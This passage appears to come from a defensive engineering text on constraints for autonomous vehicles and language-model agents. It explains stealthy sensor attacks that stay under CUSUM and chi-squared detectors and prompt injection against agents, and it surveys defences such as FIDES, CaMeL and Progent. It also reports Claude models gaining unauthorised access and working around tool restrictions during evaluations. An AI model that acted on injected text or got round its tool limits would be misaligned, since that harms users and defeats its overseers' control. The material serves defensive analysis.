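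A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test looks for this kind of persistent small error. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) gives its usual form:

C_k = max(0, C_{k−1} + z_k − b)

Here z_k measures the size of the latest residual, and b is an allowance for normal noise. The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold τ, then resets C to zero. With z_k = |r_k|, b = 1 m and τ = 5 m, an attacker who adds 1.9 m per reading raises C by 0.9 m each time and triggers the alarm on the sixth reading. An attacker who adds exactly 1 m per reading never triggers it, but still adds 30 m in total in half a minute.

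*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculates upper limits on the estimation error that an attacker can cause without triggering any alarm. For false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the limit under the chi-squared test is at least twice the limit under CUSUM. Both limits exist only if errors in the controlled system die out by themselves. Position errors often persist, because position is the running total of past movement.

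*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attack that exploits this in a lane-keeping car. The attacker changes one signal, the car's distance from the lane centre. The attacker first records normal network traffic and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the next value from the previous 40 samples. During the attack, the car receives the predicted value plus a slowly growing offset, and its own steering controller steers it out of the lane.

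The car ended up 1.25 m off course in a lane with 0.9 m on either side of the centre, and was outside the lane for 9.21 seconds of the 9.6-second attack. Seven monitors were running, including five learned intrusion detectors and a chi-squared test. Each was set to give false alarms on 1% of normal samples. During the attack, none raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples, and the chi-squared test raised one on 0.3%, less often than in normal driving. An attacker with full knowledge of the car's design did no better.

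The simulated vehicle weighed only 380 kg and moved at only 20 km/h, so the distances won't apply to other cars. The same monitors would probably have this weakness on other cars, because none of the seven had an independent measurement of the car's position in its lane. A second sensor with a 0.5 m threshold would have limited the undetected error to 0.5 m plus the sensor's noise.

Experiments on other vehicles give widely varying results:

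- **Drone autopilot:** In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), false signals moved the PX4 autopilot's estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees, about 33 m, every three seconds. The autopilot's consistency ratio stayed below its limit of 1.
- **Drone in straight and changing flight:** *SSD* (2025) tests an attack that never pushed the detection statistic over its threshold in straight flight. It did so after 31 seconds when the drone's motion kept changing.
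- **Drone and rover with a CUSUM test:** A slow satellite-position attack in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) could go unnoticed for about 15 seconds on the drone and 18.5 seconds on the rover.
- **Small robot:** In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), an attacker had to keep the position error under 2 cm to avoid detection.

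The robot result shows that physical checks can be strict when the sensors are accurate and the motion is easy to predict. For a drone in gusty wind, engineers have to allow larger residuals, and an attacker can use all of that allowance.

A physical check is also weaker if the attacker can observe the vehicle's motion. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (2025) tests an attack on drones that compare satellite positions with an inertial sensor. The attacker uses readings from a second inertial sensor, which moves in step with the drone, to make the false positions consistent with the drone's real motion.

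### Attacks on several sensors at once

Designers often assume that an attacker won't reach every sensor at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens when camera and LiDAR data contain the same false object. They took 400 recorded street scenes, pasted a car or pedestrian into each image, and added matching laser points 20 to 40 m ahead. The perception model accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%): 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians.

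The researchers edited the data directly, which assumes that an attacker can project the image and inject the laser returns within the same fraction of a second. That would be difficult beside a moving car. The experiment still shows a weakness in the design. The model attached image features to the laser points before it detected objects, so the two sensors never produced separate detections that a program could compare. Such a program could have rejected a phantom that appeared in only one sensor's detections, though it would still have accepted matching phantoms in both.

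An attacker may be able to defeat several sensors with one object, without coordinating two devices. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object shaped so that a driving system misses it on both sensors and drives into it. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) includes an object that also defeats radar, by combining a smooth metal surface with a colour patch and reflective material. In these cases, even entirely separate sensors can fail together because the object is a common cause. The analyst therefore has to consider how one object or signal could affect every sensor that observes it.

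### When the sensors disagree

Two conflicting readings show that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. Some systems decide by comparing each sensor's reading with a combined estimate, which can lead them to reject the accurate sensor.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system by spoofing the satellite positions in recorded driving data. The software combines satellite positioning, LiDAR and inertial sensors, and uses a chi-squared test to discard outliers. In 76% of ten-second periods, even the best attack they found moved the position estimate by less than 0.9 m, the distance needed to leave a local road. In 14% of periods, however, it moved the estimate by more than 2 m. The estimate had been uncertain in these periods, so the software gave the false satellite data more weight. The estimate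 then moved so far that the software discarded the correct LiDAR position as an outlier.

An attacker can wait for such a period. Given two minutes, the researchers' attack pushed the position estimate off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings, taking under 35 seconds on average. Comparing the satellite and LiDAR positions directly would have exposed the conflict, because the attack had not changed the LiDAR data, but the program would still have needed a rule for how to respond.

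If one of the two errors is clearly less dangerous, the program can use the more cautious reading, such as the shorter distance. A vehicle can also continue for a short time on predictions from its last trusted position. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found in simulation that methods relying on such predictions perform worse when an attack lasts long or affects several sensors. The use of predictions therefore needs a time limit, after which the vehicle must stop, land or give control to a person.

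The fallback shouldn't depend on the disputed sensor. Tan and colleagues use a zero-velocity command as the fallback, which a drone can follow only if it can measure its own velocity. The drone could do this in their tests because they falsified data on the way to the filter and left the flight controller's own estimate intact.

Stopping whenever two sensors disagree also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the vehicle, since corrupting either sensor is enough.

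| Arrangement | Sensors an attacker must corrupt to cause an unlimited, unseen error | Sensors an attacker must corrupt to force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, stop on disagreement | 2 | 1 |
| Three sensors, continue while two agree | 2 | 2 |

The third sensor makes it harder for an attacker to force a stop, but only while all three are in use. If the program permanently excludes a sensor after one disagreement, a brief disturbance leaves the vehicle with two sensors, and the next disturbance stops it. Engineers can let an excluded sensor return after a long period of agreement, although an attacker who waits that long could then use the sensor again.

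Such stops are a realistic goal for an attacker. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on LiDAR data alone caused emergency braking in simulated vehicles that had several sensors. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), the attacker parks a vehicle in the lane and places a cardboard box off the road in front of it. The driving software mistakes them for a queue and waits permanently, even though every sensor reading is correct. Trentinaglia and colleagues warn that an attacker can also exploit automatic recovery by misusing a watchdog, which restarts unresponsive devices, to keep a device out of service.

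An attacker gains less from provoking an alarm when the response to it is milder. In the *Synergistic Simplex* experiments, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle in the next lane that its neural network had missed. The car completed one run in ten when the only response was a full stop. When the safety software had data on which lane the obstacle was in, it could often release the throttle instead, and the car completed seven runs in ten. However, the lane data came from the neural network, so an attacker who shifts the lane markings in the network's output could make the car slow only slightly when it needs to stop.

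### The grade and its assumptions

The constraint on the distance readings can be enforced as a bound on error. If at least one sensor stays within its stated error ε and both readings reach the comparison unaltered, the accepted distance is wrong by at most 5 m + ε, whatever the neural network outputs. Authentication can help to ensure that the readings arrive unaltered. Tests for drift within the 5 m are useful additions, but their detection rates are known only from measurement.

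Some vehicles cannot meet these conditions. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that small drones typically lack the necessary redundant sensors and rely on simple signal checks that a skilled attacker can evade. Designers of these drones have to add a sensor, restrict where the drone may fly, or record the constraint as measured.

The grade can also change after the design is finished. If a supplier moves both sensors onto one circuit board, the comparison program will still pass its old tests, but a single compromised board could falsify both readings. The engineers therefore need to repeat the trace after every change to the hardware, wiring or software on either route.

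## Checking where inputs come from

A second sensor can limit the error in a measured distance, but most emails, commands and documents have no second source. For these, engineers often rely on *provenance*, the recorded and checkable origin of an input. Suppose an office agent pays invoices a company receives by email, and an email that appears to come from a regular supplier gives a new bank account number. A check might try to establish that the supplier sent the email and nobody altered it (origin), that the account belongs to the supplier (truth), and that a supplier is allowed to direct the agent's actions (authority).

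Cryptography verifies only an input's origin. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's computer can send a correctly signed email containing the attacker's own account number. Origin, truth and authority therefore need separate constraints, with different grades.

| | Constraint | What could enforce it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The mail gateway shall reject any invoice without a valid signature from a registered supplier | A signature check | Enforceable, if the supplier's key is secret |
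| Authority | Text from an email shall not choose the agent's actions or the recipient of a payment | A program outside the model that tracks where each piece of data came from | Enforceable, if the program labels the data correctly and misses no flow |
| Truth | The agent shall pay only into accounts that belong to the supplier | Nothing in the email; the gate needs a second record, such as the account number in the contract | Not settled by provenance |

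### Message codes and counters

The electronic control units in a car exchange short messages over shared wiring, and an attacker's device on that wiring can send messages too. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol*, a standard from a consortium of vehicle makers and suppliers, provides a way to verify that a message is authentic and fresh. For a wheel-speed reading on its way to the brake controller, the steps are roughly as follows:

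1. The sensor unit and the brake controller each hold a copy of the same secret key.
2. The sensor unit combines the reading, say 0 km/h, with a counter that rises with every message, say 1,047. From these and the key, it calculates a short number, the *message authentication code*.
3. It sends the reading, the code and all or part of the counter.
4. The brake controller repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ.
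5. It also discards the message if the counter is not higher than the last one it accepted.

An attacker who changes the reading needs a new code and cannot calculate one without the key. The counter prevents *replay*, in which an attacker records a genuine 0 km/h message while the car is parked and sends it again on the motorway. AUTOSAR has also defined a profile without a counter, under which the receiver would accept the recorded message.

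One AUTOSAR profile shortens the code to 24 bits to save space. A random guess has a 1 in 2^24 (about 16.8 million) chance of succeeding. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need 4.7 hours on average, so the receiver should count rejected messages and raise an alarm long before then. Unlike a classifier's error rate, the chance of a successful guess follows from the length of the code, and an attacker cannot improve it by learning from rejections. The constraint is enforceable as long as the key stays secret and the algorithm is sound.

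A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. An attacker who can hold messages back could deliver each one two seconds late, in the right order, and pass every check. A timestamp exposes the delay, but both units then need clocks that the attacker cannot change.

Another weakness of shared keys is that every unit that can check a code can also create one. If the entertainment system holds the same key as the wheel-speed sensor, an attacker who takes over the entertainment system can forge wheel speeds. Engineers can give each pair of units its own key, or use a *digital signature*, which the sender creates with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. Signatures take more space and computing time. Either method can also protect commands sent from the controller to the brakes.

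### Authenticated satellite navigation

A satellite cannot share a secret key with every receiver on Earth, since anyone with a receiver could then forge its messages. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, avoids this by releasing each key only after using it. According to the European Space Agency, this authentication service became operational on 24 July 2025 and was the first of its kind in satellite navigation. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes how a receiver checks the data.

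The receiver starts with a public key, which it uses to verify the signature on a root key. A satellite then broadcasts its navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections, with a code made from a key that is still secret. More than 30 seconds later, the system discloses that key. The receiver checks it by repeatedly applying a one-way function, which produces the root key if the disclosed key is genuine. It can then recalculate the code and compare it with the one the satellite sent.

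Once a key is public, anyone can make valid codes with it. The receiver must therefore be sure that the data arrived before the key was disclosed, which requires a reasonably accurate clock that the attacker has not set. Galileo offers a slower type of authentication for receivers with less accurate clocks.

The check would expose an attacker who broadcasts invented orbits, but it does not protect the distance measurement. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of the signals, and the current service authenticates only the data they carry. If an attacker records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it one microsecond late, the satellite appears 300 m further away, although the data are unchanged. The European Union states that the service does not guarantee the calculated position and is not for safety-critical use on its own. A further service will protect the distance measurement,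 according to the page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* from the EU's space agency, EUSPA.

For a drone, the constraint "the navigation software shall use only authenticated Galileo data" is therefore enforceable, but it does not limit the position error, so the filter that keeps the drone inside its airspace still needs a second measurement or a larger margin.

Authentic data can still come from a faulty source or show a misleading scene. Galileo authenticates messages even from satellites that it flags as "Unhealthy", so receivers have to check that flag separately. Similarly, a camera that signs its images can prove that an image has not been altered since the camera signed it, but the signature is still valid if a printed pattern in the scene hides a pedestrian from the image classifier.

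An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any data. Special hardware can hold a key without revealing it, but an attacker who controls the device around it may still get false readings signed. Designers therefore need a way to revoke a key and a safe response for when no valid key is available. For example, Galileo's operators can broadcast an authenticated alert that requires receivers to stop using the service.

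### Telling the model which text to trust

Hidden instructions in a genuine email are a problem of authority, because a language-model agent should treat the email's text as information, not as a command.

A common approach is to mark each passage as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and to train the model to give the passages different weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes this training and its side effect, which is that text with a wrongly privileged mark gains influence over the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that even when the marks are right, models infer the source of a text largely from its style. Written rules have a similar weakness, because attackers can manipulate how the model interprets them (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). In all these cases the network itself has to enforce the constraint.

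Training can still make successful attacks much rarer. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models without any outside defence. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They caution against treating the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and attackers who could adapt in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested. The constraint therefore remains a measured one, even when no attack succeeds in the test.

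### Labels outside the model

*Information-flow control* moves enforcement into an ordinary program, which labels each piece of data, carries the label along as the agent uses the data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built Microsoft's FIDES this way and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

FIDES uses one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and combining two documents leaves only the readers they have in common. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The two main rules the program applies are that a consequential action needs a trusted decision behind it and that data may go only to people on its list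 of readers.

Applied to an ordinary agent, these rules soon stop most work. Once the agent has read one outside email, its whole conversation is untrusted, and so is every action it proposes afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails and wants it sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model requests the emails. The program stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
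2. The planner asks a second, *quarantined* model to summarise the variable. This model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable labelled untrusted.
3. The planner sends that variable to the colleague named by the user.

The planner has not read the emails, so its choice of action and recipient remains trusted. If the next step depends on their content, such as whether an email requests a meeting, the quarantined model can be limited to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may influence that answer but cannot use it to pass on a command. Costa and colleagues did not include this restriction in their test.

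They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Ray also drew cases. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES without rule checks carried out 21, because the planner could still choose to open a variable. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The difference lay in how many ordinary tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

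| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four areas. The exception was travel, where the rules rarely hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o handled variables poorly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

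The absence of successful attacks also depended on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The experiment therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data won't know the attacks in advance.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the same separation more strictly. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). An interpreter then executes the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls for them. Because the program is already written, text in an email cannot add a step to it.

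An attacker can still corrupt a value without changing the program's steps. In one CaMeL example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel could substitute another address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source then blocks the message, even if the address is Bob's.

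Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. They also built CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the program before running it. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks. Another 22 failed under both because the planner wrote a program that did not do the task.

A written program also lets engineers check some constraints that a gate monitoring a single run cannot enforce, such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated". CaMeLoT can examine every path through the program and reject the program if any path leaves a ticket open. In a test on security-incident work, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Passing the check only establishes that the program will request the resolution or escalation, which could still fail if the ticketing system is down.

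Planning in advance limits an agent even before any rules apply, because the agent can't add a step after an unexpected result. On a set of industrial-maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had set no rules on data, so the whole loss came from separating planning from untrusted data.

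### Lost and missing labels

Labels can disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database. An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the first two agents. The coordinating agent then inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with separate channels.

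Data can also influence an outcome without being copied into it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how CaMeL can miss this influence. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that would change the flag never runs, so CaMeL does not label the flag as secret. Anyone who sees that the flag is still "rich" knows the balance is high.

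Garby and colleagues built a replacement and used the proof checker Lean to prove its tracking rules sound. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its data rules switched off. Switching those rules on halves CaMeL's score. But proving the tracking rules sound does not ensure that data was labeled correctly when it entered.

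A company may label its own database as trusted even though applicants or customers may have written some of the fields. Labeling data by who could have written it is safer than labeling it by where it is stored, and FIDES's design allows labels that list possible writers.

Authentic sources can also be compromised. If an attacker takes over a manager's account, the agent receives the attacker's instructions with a correct label and full authority. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) excludes malicious text in trusted sources from its threat model, as do CaMeL and FIDES. An STPA-Sec analyst should record a compromised trusted source as a separate scenario and look for a constraint that does not depend on the label, such as a payment cap or limits on the agent's tools.

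### Labels that spread too far

Cautious tracking has the opposite problem, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can become unusable unless designers find safe rules for relaxing labels.

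A system that tracks how data influences decisions can flag harmless cases and still miss real influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES's method, which wrongly flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases and missed 23 of 40 in which data influenced a decision indirectly. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, had accepted such misses because blocking all indirect influence would forbid too many useful actions. *Ghost in the Agent*'s own tool raised one false alarm and missed three cases in the same two groups, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in another group, which mixed several sources on overlapping topics.

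A person can also relax a label. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the extended agent completed a similar share of tasks to FIDES but needed 19.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

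Endorsement gives authority to everything in the email, however, including any line the user overlooked, so the constraint's reliability depends on how carefully the user read it. Approving ten actions takes longer but shows the user what the agent is about to do. For a constraint on payments, the designers could let the user endorse the list of jobs but still require approval of each new recipient.

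### False content in a permitted place

An agent can follow every label correctly and still act on false information. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would still send that summary to the right person, because its rule allows untrusted content in the message. A stricter rule could require trusted content as well, but then the agent could not send summaries of outside emails.

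The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote a complete program before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a branch but could influence which one the agent took. For example, if the program included a step to close any cookie notice, an advertisement imitating one could lead the agent to a malicious site.

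Foerster and colleagues tried two checks: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found. They also built attacks to expose the limits of each check, and expect any such defence for these agents to be probabilistic. A rule can't test for a fixed meaning in a click, since the same click may close a notice or open a harmful page. A bank transfer is easier to constrain, because the invoice agent's gate can compare the account number with the one in the signed contract and hold the payment if they differ.

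## Restricting an AI agent's access to tools

The invoice agent needs a payment tool, so its gate has to check every payment. Engineers can leave the tool out of an agent that never needs to pay anyone. Apart from the text it shows its user, a language-model agent affects the world only by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, change a calendar entry or run a command. Limiting those calls therefore limits the harm the agent can do. This applies the principle of *least privilege*, under which each component gets only the permissions that its current task requires.

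*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a small agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. In the paper's example, the user adds a noon appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent's email about the change then reveals the appointment to colleagues. No attacker is involved in this example, but one could try to cause the same disclosure, for example with a calendar invitation whose description contains instructions for the agent.

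### Six limits on a tool call

Least privilege covers more than the list of tools. The settings below are illustrative.

| What is limited | Setting for the calendar agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calendar and email only | Uploading the calendar to a website |
| Arguments | `update_event` may change only start and end times | Writing private details into a meeting's description |
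| Credentials | Access to this user's calendar only | Changing a colleague's calendar |
| Order | Email only after an event has changed | Messages that have nothing to do with a change |
| Frequency | One email per attendee per change, and 20 changes a day | A flood of messages |
| Duration | Permissions end when the conflict is resolved | Actions after the task is over |

The limit on arguments is easy to overlook. Attendees can read a meeting's description in their own calendars, so `update_event` can disclose the appointment just as `send_email` can, and a rule that covers only email would not prevent this. The analyst should check who will be able to see the value of each argument.

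A program outside the model can enforce all six limits exactly, if it has a trusted clock and counters and the agent has no other route to the calendar or the mail server. Engineers could instead write the limits into the agent's prompt, but then enforcement would depend solely on the model following the prompt.

### Restrictions that models worked around

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. An operator should therefore try to reach the internet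 from inside the agent's environment before starting the agent, instead of relying on the configuration file.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were less severe and fall into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. The cases therefore show that models work around restrictions,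 but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

An analyst can turn these categories into constraints. A short link redirects to another address, so a gate has to check every address in the chain, not only the one in the agent's request. Reading a web page and submitting a form need separate permissions. Another organisation's paywall or access token is outside the operator's control, so the operator can only restrict which sites the agent may contact.

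An exception can defeat even a well-designed rule. Willison (2026) describes a fetch tool that was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This restriction stops an attacker who tells the model to add private data to the end of a web address. But Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links inside pages. An attacker can publish a page with many links and infer private data from the link the agent follows. With 1,000 links, one choice can reveal three digits of a number.

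Anthropic responded to the October cases by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that new monitoring tools worked reliably. According to Rijo, those tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is a judge, so it supports only a measured constraint. Disconnecting the network gives an enforceable constraint but rules out any test that needs the web.

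### From requirements to rules on tools

To derive their rules, Doshi and colleagues first list the people the calendar agent affects and what each of them values, then define the violation of each value as a loss. For example, disclosing private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is a late notice, because attendees value timely news. The researchers then identify which behaviour could cause each loss, write a requirement against it, and restate the requirement in terms of data and tool calls.

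| | Requirement | Restated as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Notifications contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. No email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Notification | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to each attendee directly follows every `update_event` |

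The first rule limits where data may flow, and the second limits the order of actions. The restatement replaces two vague words with conditions a program can test. The program tests "private" by checking who is on the guest list, and "promptly" by checking that the required action comes next.

A component outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply rules from four tiers:

- **Block:** It refuses unacceptable flows, such as private data going into an email.
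- **Require:** It demands certain actions, such as a notice to each attendee after a change.
- **Allow:** It lets safe actions through without asking, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- **Confirm:** It asks the user about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, such as including private information in an email.

These rules need labels on the data and the tools. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, such labels are optional, and agents' software is advised not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose making at least three labels compulsory: what the tool can do (read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified. A gate could then block confidential data from any tool that writes to the outside, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

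The researchers tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that violates a stated requirement. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

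This check covers only sequences of steps up to the chosen length, so with a limit of ten steps the analyser would miss a leak that takes eleven. It also assumes that the labels are correct. When the paper was written, Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would intercept a real agent's tool calls.

### Testing the two calendar rules

The notification rule belongs to the "require" tier, which a gate cannot enforce alone. After `update_event`, the gate can block every other action until the emails have gone out, but it cannot make the agent write them. If the agent crashes, or hidden instructions cause it to conclude that the task is finished, Bob will not be told that the meeting has moved and will still arrive at noon.

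A separate component therefore has to send the notice. Engineers could replace `update_event` with a tool called `move_event`, which saves the new time and queues the notices in one database transaction, so that neither can happen without the other. An ordinary program then sends the queued messages and alerts the user if the mail server rejects one. The agent still decides whether to move the meeting, but once it moves the meeting, sending the notice no longer depends on the agent. Engineers can then enforce the constraint up to the mail server, assuming the guest list is correct.

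Applied strictly, the privacy rule conflicts with the notification rule. To find the scheduling conflict, the agent has to read the appointment, which only the user may see. Everything the model writes afterwards may derive from the appointment and is treated as equally private, so the gate has to block the email to Bob that the notification rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest an even more conservative option, blocking all email after `list_events`, which has the same result.

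They also mention workarounds, including hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes and allowing emails that use an approved template. A template suits `move_event` because a program can fill in the meeting's title and new time from Bob's own calendar entry, without any text from the model. However, Bob still learns that something prevented the noon meeting, and a gate that monitors a single run cannot detect whether private reasons influenced the choice of 3 p.m.

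The rule also assumes that the labels are correct. The guest list is a good source of labels because a program can read it exactly, but if the user types "clinic at noon, need to move this" into the description of Bob's meeting, the rule wrongly treats Bob as entitled to read that note. Labels from tool makers are even less reliable, since an attacker could publish a tool labelled "read-only" that sends data elsewhere. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, and suggest that companies otherwise limit agents to trusted vendors or require certification.

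### Permissions written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a separate set of rules for each request that a general assistant receives, because nobody could write them all by hand. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "`send_slack_msg` only to alice". An ordinary program checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

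In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model therefore proposes access to three more tools. This widens the permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow to allow messages to that name only. This takes effect automatically.
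4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries, but no rule allows `send_email`, so the program blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The same email could also fool the model that writes the rules, so Progent does not rely on that model to recognise a dangerous change. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning they allow nothing the old rules did not. A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, checks this. Any other change needs approval, even one that exchanges one permission for another, because the new permission was not in the old set.

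Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the initial rules alone lowered it to 2.5%. On ASB, a second benchmark of attacks on agents, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent remained as useful on both. Newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks much better without any outside defence, so there is less room to lower their attack success rate.

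The simulated user in these tests approved every request for wider permissions, so the solver's warnings never led to a refusal, and the low attack rates came from the rule-writing model. A system can enforce the constraint that the agent makes no call outside its current rules, but tests are used to measure whether those rules allow only what the task needs. An attacker who aims text at the rule-writing model, and finds a user who approves everything, could succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 review of such defences, also warns that hostile text in tool results may loosen the rules during an update.

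Progent also accepts fixed rules that hold for every task, and constraints from an STPA-Sec analysis should be written as these rules. Progent applies them first, so a task's own rules cannot override a ban. They cannot override a broad permission either, even when the task doesn't need it, so the fixed rules should be mainly bans. Rules on tool calls cannot prevent harm from permitted calls, as when an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product among several valid options, or harm from the text that the agent shows its user.

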